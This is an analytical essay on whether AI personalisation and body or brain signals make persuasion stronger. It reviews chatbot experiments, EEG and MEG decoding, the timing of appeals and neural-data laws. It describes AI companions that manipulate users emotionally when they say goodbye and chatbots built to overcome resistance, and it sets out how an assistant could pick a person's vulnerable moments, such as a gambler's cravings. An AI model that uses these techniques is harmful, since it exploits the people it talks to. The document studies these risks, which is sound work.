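AI posts written with true data about the reader scored 0.38 points higher than posts written with false data, but no higher than posts written without data, so the whole gap came from false data making the posts worse. The political messages written without data did best, although their lead over those written with true data could easily be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader made no clear difference either.

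Donations are the exception. True data raised them significantly compared with no data, by about a quarter of a cent per post. But the first charity experiment, with 658 participants, found no significant gain from true data over no data.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that their result doesn't prove personalisation can't work. They tested one model with one way of prompting, and they expect other experiments to find some advantage.

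### Newer models and longer contact

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, but a better model doesn't necessarily gain more from personal data. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide whether a fictional city should approve a budget for the risks of a flood-barrier project. Experts recommended the budget, then an assistant built on GPT-5.4 argued against their recommendation. The assistant gave everyone the same arguments, but for some people it explained them with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies.

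The plain, unpersonalised assistant shifted people's confidence most. Adding either personal analogies or a warm tone made the assistant less persuasive, and adding both did no better than adding neither. Every version led most people who had approved the budget to reject it, with no detectable difference between versions. However, the personalised assistant told people it was basing its explanation on their background, which a subtler persuader would avoid. It also couldn't choose different arguments for different people, and doing so might have helped more than changing the analogies.

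Yazan and colleagues also describe a series of political experiments by Lin and colleagues that shows why a control group matters. In the first three experiments, every chatbot had personal data, and personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. The fourth added a group without personalisation, and there was no significant difference between the groups with and without it.

Results also depend on who judges the message. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) used a model to generate replies to toxic Reddit comments. Crowd workers found the replies more persuasive when the model had both the conversation and the user's past comments, but several other ways of adding context made replies worse. The raters had not written the toxic comments, so the experiment couldn't show whether a reply would work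 on the person it was written for. In a field experiment by Bär and colleagues, which Cima's team cites, replies tailored to the hateful post could increase toxicity, whereas generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

Personal data might matter more over repeated conversations with a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version could draw on earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. Whichever version people used, their views of how competent and useful the chatbot was, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept using it.

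Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. A persuader could benefit if people told it more, but these chatbots gave advice rather than arguing for a position. Five days is also short compared with the months many people have spent talking to the same assistant.

### A chatbot that receives pulse and pupil data

Unlike these experiments, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested signals from the body. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, lasting six to eight minutes each. The model argued against an opinion the person had chosen, and its replies were at most two sentences long.

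Each participant had four conversations with the chatbot, two with sensing and two without. In the sensing conversations, the chatbot received a summary at every turn of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with their resting averages. Participants first had one conversation of each kind without knowing about the sensing. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot could read their signals, and they had one more of each kind.

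Before this disclosure, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across the whole study, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side with sensing (0.06 to 1.07). People moved at least one point towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. These counts exclude three of the 96 conversations because the person started out neutral.

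Unlike most neuromarketing research, this experiment tests whether sensing changes minds. If the effect is real and the signals caused it, it is very large. The effect was 0.57 points on a 1-to-7 opinion scale, or 9.5% of the range. On Hackenburg's 100-point scale that would be 9.5 points, about 22 times the benefit of ordinary personal data and as much as an average conversation achieved in total. The lower end of the confidence interval would be about one point on that scale. This comparison is rough because the scales and topics differ.

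After disclosure, the advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. The experiment can't show that telling people about the sensors protected them, because the conversations after disclosure always came last, and tiredness or familiarity could have contributed to the drop. There was also no clear sign that sensing moved opinions less after disclosure. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that warnings did not remove the advantage of political adverts matched to personality.

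### Was it the signals or the instruction?

When sensing was on, Wei and colleagues gave the chatbot data about the person and told it to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. When sensing was off, they removed both the data and these instructions. Telling a chatbot to consider how its listener feels might make it argue better even without pulse data.

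A small test the team ran beforehand gives some evidence on this. Five people supplied 63 remarks they had made while their heart rate was raised, and said what emotion they had felt. The chatbot replied to each remark with or without the signals, and with or without an instruction to use them. Four researchers who didn't know which version they were reading judged whether each reply adapted to the person's emotion. The table shows how often they thought it did.

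| | With signals | Without signals |
|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 99.6% | 15.1% |
| Without the instruction | 2.8% | 7.1% |

The chatbot rarely adapted visibly when it had only the instruction, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. It adapted even less with the signals alone, so it did not use them unless told to.

But the test can't show that the chatbot needed accurate signals to adapt. It is told to respond to numbers, and it may respond just as readily to made-up ones. If a false reading suggested stress, the chatbot could adopt a reassuring tone, and the judges would still see adaptation. They were not asked whether the chatbot had identified the right emotion, or whether its reply was more persuasive.

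The instruction could also have changed the chatbot's style in ways unrelated to emotion. In the main experiment, 91.9% of its replies contained a question mark with sensing off, compared with 67.9% with sensing on. For example, it answered one person with two rhetorical questions about whether art has to be human when sensing was off, but with sensing on it told another flatly that relying on AI tools weakens students' ability to think for themselves.

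A question can take up half of a two-sentence reply, so a chatbot that asks one almost every time may come across as evasive. That might explain the chatbot's low rating of 2.33. If so, telling it to ask fewer questions might have had much the same effect as sensing with a headset. Hackenburg's results show that changing the instructions alone can make a real difference to persuasion. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the change in style made the chatbot more persuasive, and the signals themselves may have caused part of that change.

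The paper lists four limitations: disclosure always came halfway through, each conversation was about a different topic, the sample was small and drawn from a university, and the team tested only one model. It does not list the combination of data and instruction as a limitation, although the team acknowledges in the discussion that the two jointly shaped the replies. The team also recommends that a system remove both when users turn sensing off. That is sensible for an off switch, but an experiment that removes both at once cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the instruction.

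### How false signals could settle it

The missing control is a chatbot given the same instruction and realistic but false signals. Researchers could give it the person's own readings from a different moment or an earlier conversation. These would have the same format and a plausible range for that person, but would not reflect their reaction to the latest argument. Readings from another participant would also work, though they might look odd next to the person's own resting averages.

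If the chatbot were equally persuasive with true and shuffled signals, the momentary readings would have added nothing, and the gain would have come from the instruction or the change in style. If it were more persuasive with true signals, they would have carried useful information, but part of the gap might still come from the false signals doing harm, as false profiles did in the charity experiments. For example, a chatbot might annoy someone by trying to calm them when they are already calm.

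The experiment would therefore also need a chatbot that receives no signals but has the best ordinary instructions available, such as Hackenburg's prompt to use facts and evidence. A real persuader without sensors would use similar instructions, so a chatbot with signals has to persuade better than this one to show that sensing helps.

Such an experiment would need more than 24 people. If true signals accounted for half of the 1.42-point difference, and ratings varied as much as they did for Wei's team, an experiment with about 50 people would have an 80% chance of detecting their effect. If they accounted for a quarter, it would need about 200 people. Wei's team gave each participant an A$20 gift card, so doing the same for 200 people would cost A$4,000. Detecting a shift in opinion as small as the one Hackenburg's team found for ordinary personal data would take tens of thousands of people.

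## Why might neuromarketing's record be a poor guide to future AI?

Neuromarketers typically show finished adverts once to a few dozen people and average their reactions. An AI system could talk to one person for months, write new messages for that person and revise those messages within seconds. Methods this different may not have the same limits, so neuromarketing's modest record could make future AI look safer than it is.

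The record could also make AI look more dangerous than it is, because people at home are more distracted and have firmer habits than volunteers in a laboratory. To judge either argument, we need to know which of the four steps from signal to influence it applies to: an informative signal, new information, a better message or changed behaviour.

### Learning about one person over months

Long contact mainly strengthens the first step, because a persuader can average many readings from one person instead of one reading from each of many people. Suppose a sensor's reading averages 0.22 standard deviations higher when a message works on someone than when it doesn't. This is roughly the gap the pooled fMRI analysis found between successful and unsuccessful messages.

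Suppose a persuader uses a wearable sensor to learn whether a woman responds to warnings or to flattery, and only warnings work on her. After one message of each kind, the sensor would indicate the right answer 56% of the time. After 68 of each, it would do so 90% of the time, and an AI assistant that sent her ten such messages a day would reach that accuracy in two weeks. The example assumes that the noise in each reading is independent and, generously, that a wearable sensor is as good as a brain scanner.

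Research on brain decoding, or working out from a recording of brain activity what someone saw, heard or did, suggests that long recordings help. In *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025) combined eight public datasets in which 84 volunteers looked at pictures for a total of 498 hours. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the amount of recording doubled, and it had not levelled off even when all the data was used.

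Predictions improved steadily with more recordings of the same person, but only slightly with recordings of more people. In the EEG dataset with the most people, going from 24 to 48 people raised the correlation between predicted and actual image features by only 0.004, which could easily be chance. A study that records each of 30 people once is therefore a poor way to find out what a device could learn about one of them.

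The results in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) are compatible with this finding, though they seem to show the opposite. Once the study had enough people, recording each one for longer soon stopped helping, and about two minutes per person was enough for a task in which people imagined moving. But the study tested its models on people who weren't in the training data, and a longer recording of one person mostly helps a model learn about that person.

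The gains diminish as recordings get longer, though. Going from 100 hours to 200 helps only as much as going from 10 to 20. Banville and colleagues estimate that $131,000 of EEG recording, or about 500 hours at their hourly price, would bring the correlation to between 0.12 and 0.20. Reaching a correlation of 0.01 took about 5,000 picture viewings with EEG, compared with 57 with the most powerful fMRI scanner.

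Long contact also makes the second step harder, because after two weeks the assistant can learn from the woman's replies and actions too. None of these decoding studies tested whether a sensor would add anything to those.

An AI can also adapt within seconds without a sensor. The insurance chatbot in *Persuasion Games using Large Language Models* (2024) used a second model to label the emotion behind each of the customer's remarks. The experiment by Wei's team is the nearest test of adapting to live body signals, but it can't separate the effect of the signals from the effect of the instructions that came with them.

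### Decoding words from brain recordings

Brain decoding without surgery has improved quickly. Much of the progress has come from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the faint magnetic fields that the brain's electrical activity produces. MEG captures more than EEG does, but it usually needs a bulky machine in a magnetically shielded room.

Meta's Brain2Qwerty uses MEG to decode sentences that people are typing. In the published experiment, volunteers typed sentences they had memorised, and the system had an average character error rate of 29% (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*). *Myovox* (2026) gives slightly different figures for the same system, 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG.

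For a second version, the team collected about 22,000 sentences from only nine people and reached a word error rate of 39%. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Brain2Qwerty v2 That Converts Thoughts Into Text Without Surgery* reports accuracy of up to 78%. Before a language model corrected the text, the character error rate was 28%, only slightly lower than the first version's, though the two tests may not have been equally hard.

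A system like Brain2Qwerty could score well by exploiting the timing of the keystrokes instead of the brain signal. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested for this by replacing the recordings with artificial signals that kept the same timing. Brain2Qwerty's character accuracy fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, close to the 3.45% expected by chance, so timing explains very little of its success. Systems that decode heard words are more vulnerable to this shortcut.

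Brain2Qwerty recovers what people type, which a chatbot already receives from its users. In the picture experiments, a persuader would already know which picture he had shown. Decoding strengthens the first step, but these results add almost nothing to the second.

*The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), a contest in decoding speech from MEG, treats decoding typing as a separate problem because it isn't yet clear how to extend that method to people who can't move their fingers. Speech is much harder to decode. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) puts the best word error rate for whole sentences at 88%. In November, *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) reported a system that placed the correct word among its first ten guesses 64% of the time, 17 points better than an earlier system. If it was choosing from a list of 50 words, as entrants in the competition do, random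 guessing would score 20%.

A decoder would be far more useful to a persuader if it could detect thoughts people keep to themselves, such as "I don't believe this salesman", but none of these systems is designed to do that.

Decoding research gives one good reason to distrust old neuromarketing results. Banville and colleagues found that deep learning roughly doubled the accuracy of EEG decoding relative to simpler methods but improved fMRI decoding by only 10% to 20%. The gains were largest for the noisiest instruments, which are also the ones people could wear at home. A modern model might extract more from recordings like those in Venkatraman's television study, where EEG added nothing beyond what a survey provided.

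### Messages generated to produce a response

Neuromarketers mostly rank adverts that someone else has already made. An AI system can also write new ones, which gives it more to choose from. If forecasts are equally accurate, picking the best of 1,000 messages yields roughly twice the gain of picking the best of ten. A persuader without brain sensors gets the same benefit, so the question is whether brain signals can guide the writing.

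*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to steer a person's EEG towards a chosen pattern. It shows pictures, scores how closely the response to each matches the target, and generates new pictures that resemble the best ones. Most of the tests used simulated EEG. On average, the similarity score rose from 0.60 for random pictures to 0.85 for the best ones the system found.

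The team then tried the system on ten people. Each memorised a target picture, and the system used live EEG to generate pictures intended to match it. Participants rated the later pictures as more similar to the target, so this kind of loop can run on real people. But the team left four of the ten out of part of the analysis because their recordings were poor. The loop was also steering towards a picture, which is very different from steering someone towards a purchase.

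In a separate task, Li and colleagues tried to generate pictures that made people feel happier, and the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was the part of the study that tried to change how people felt, and the system used participants' own ratings as feedback instead of EEG.

Searching with a simulated brain has even less support, because the simulated responses that Sahu and Pandey tested did not track which moments of a video people replay.

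All of these methods reach the brain through the eyes and ears. Magnetic pulses, ultrasound or implanted electrodes could change brain activity directly. A persuader who could control someone's wants this way wouldn't need an informative signal or a better message, so weaknesses in the first three steps would no longer protect anyone. Neuromarketers only record brain activity, so their results are not evidence about how well stimulation could work.

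### Choosing the moment

A persuader could also use signals to decide when to speak. A man who is trying to stop gambling may ignore a betting offer on most evenings but accept the same offer when he is exhausted and miserable, so a persuader who could tell when he was in that state wouldn't need to improve the offer.

The selection formula also applies to timing if σ stands for how much the effect of the same message varies from one moment to another. Choosing the best of 100 moments gives a multiplier of 2.51, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten adverts. An assistant that is with someone all week has plenty of moments to choose from. But we don't know σ, and we can't estimate it from neuromarketing studies, because volunteers see the adverts at their appointment times.

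Sensors may be better suited to timing an offer than to ranking messages. A bad night's sleep affects someone all day, and a watch can estimate how long its wearer slept without interpreting a two-second change in pulse. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports that brain sensors paired with algorithms can already predict when people are likely to be productive and when they should take a break. A seller could use the same predictions to decide when to make an offer.

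Self-reports may also be less accurate here, and so easier for a sensor to improve on. *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026), a catalogue of the weaknesses that fraudsters exploit, describes George Loewenstein's work on the "hot–cold empathy gap", in which calm people underestimate how strongly hunger, fear or craving will drive them later. A gambler who says on Monday morning that he won't bet again may mean it, but a sensor might predict what he does on Friday night better than he can. The sensor would then add information that self-report lacks, which most of the measures in the previous sections failed to do.

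It is less clear whether a sensor would help in practice. Many fraudsters cause panic themselves with a call about a hacked bank account, so they don't need to wait for it. *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024) cites several studies suggesting that help with stress works best when it suits the person's stage of stress, and that stepping in early can prevent the stress response. State and timing can therefore matter, but these interventions are meant to help people cope, and someone at peak stress may be too distracted to listen to a sales pitch.

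Behaviour can also reveal a good moment to persuade someone. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) studied chatbots that respond with an emotional appeal when the user says goodbye. In one of its experiments, appeals that made users afraid of missing something had the strongest effects on engagement. The chatbot can time this appeal without a sensor because the user has just typed that he is leaving.

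None of these studies used a body signal to time an appeal. A proper test would compare the same offer sent at random times, at times chosen from smartwatch readings of body signals, and at times chosen from the time of day and the person's recent messages. An ethics committee would probably not approve a version that exploited gamblers' cravings, but a company could run one privately and never publish it. Of the arguments that future AI could be more dangerous, neuromarketing's record therefore does least to answer the one about timing.

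### Why the danger may be smaller than the record suggests

Publication bias probably makes the signals look more informative than they are, and companies have little reason to publicise failed forecasts. This weakens the first step of the argument.

Laboratory conditions inflate the fourth step as well. A volunteer in a scanner has little to look at except the advert, while the viewers Szirtes's team recorded at home often wandered off. If the differences between political adverts shrink in a real campaign by the factor of about 100 that Hewitt's team uses, the six extra supporters per 100,000 viewers from the weak brain signal become about six per ten million. This argument applies less to chatbots, because someone typing replies is paying attention.

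Neuromarketers have also mostly studied small decisions, such as which snack to buy or whether to give a few dollars to a film project. A passing feeling can settle such a choice, but a political or religious belief is supported by years of habit and by friends and relatives who share it. Consistent with this, Hewitt found that adverts had much less effect in the 2020 presidential race, where most voters already knew the candidates, than in the 2018 races.

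But beliefs are easier to change than this comparison suggests, as the large shifts in political opinion in Hackenburg's chatbot experiments show. People probably had no firm view on many of the issues, and the scales differ from those in the advert studies. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that AI can persuade people to buy products but not to change their political views.

People may also learn to resist. A neuromarketing study that shows each advert once can't test whether flattery still works the hundredth time. In the earlier example, the woman might tire of warnings before the assistant worked out that she responds to them. The insurance chatbot's instructions list many ways customers resist, including arguing back, attacking the source and avoiding the subject.

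The evidence that resistance protects people from targeted messages is weak. Warnings did not remove the advantage of personality-matched adverts in the study by Carrella's team, and Wei's experiment can't show that telling people about the sensors protected them. A persuader can also adapt to resistance. The insurance chatbot's second model labelled the customer's emotion and way of resisting, so that the chatbot could respond to the resistance.

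Rivals also limit influence. If both presidential campaigns use the same brain signal to choose their adverts, each gains about as many supporters as it loses to the other, so the signal may work as intended without changing the election result.

Competition protects people only when the rivals want opposite things. Two chocolate companies with better adverts may cancel out each other's gains in market share while persuading people to eat more chocolate. A lonely person talking to a companion app hears from no rival, and neither does a pensioner on the phone to a fraudster. Sam Altman has worried about the whole world talking to one model, which would be the same problem on a much larger scale.

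### What the law lets a persuader collect

Signals help a persuader only if the persuader can obtain them. *Article 5* of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerability because of age, disability, or social or economic situation, but doesn't mention temporary states such as a craving or lack of sleep. Lawmakers added a ban on emotion recognition after the first proposal (*Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025). That ban applies only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes (*EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*). Elsewhere, companies that use emotion recognition must tell people about it.

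The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law (Antonopoulos, *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*), though the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices case by case. At least six states have passed laws on neural data. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the definitions in the first four.

| State | What the law covers | Main gap for a persuader to use |
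|---|---|---|
| California | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural information |
| Colorado | The same measurements | Applies only to data used to identify someone |
| Connecticut | Measurements of the brain and spinal cord | Leaves out signals from the rest of the body, such as pulse |
| Montana | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves | Excludes pupil size and breathing rate, and binds only organisations that handle genetic data |

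Californians can limit a company's use of their neural data to what it reasonably needs to provide a service, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026) recognises a right to protection from unauthorised access to brain activity and from its manipulation, but it defines neither term and sets no penalty. Delaware's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires opt-in consent for neural data and covers inferences that reveal a sensitive category of information, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026).

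Solove argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) that laws of this kind can't protect mental privacy on their own, because companies can infer so much about people's minds from other data. Consent is also a limited barrier, since about half of the people with working webcams agreed when McDuff's team asked to film them.
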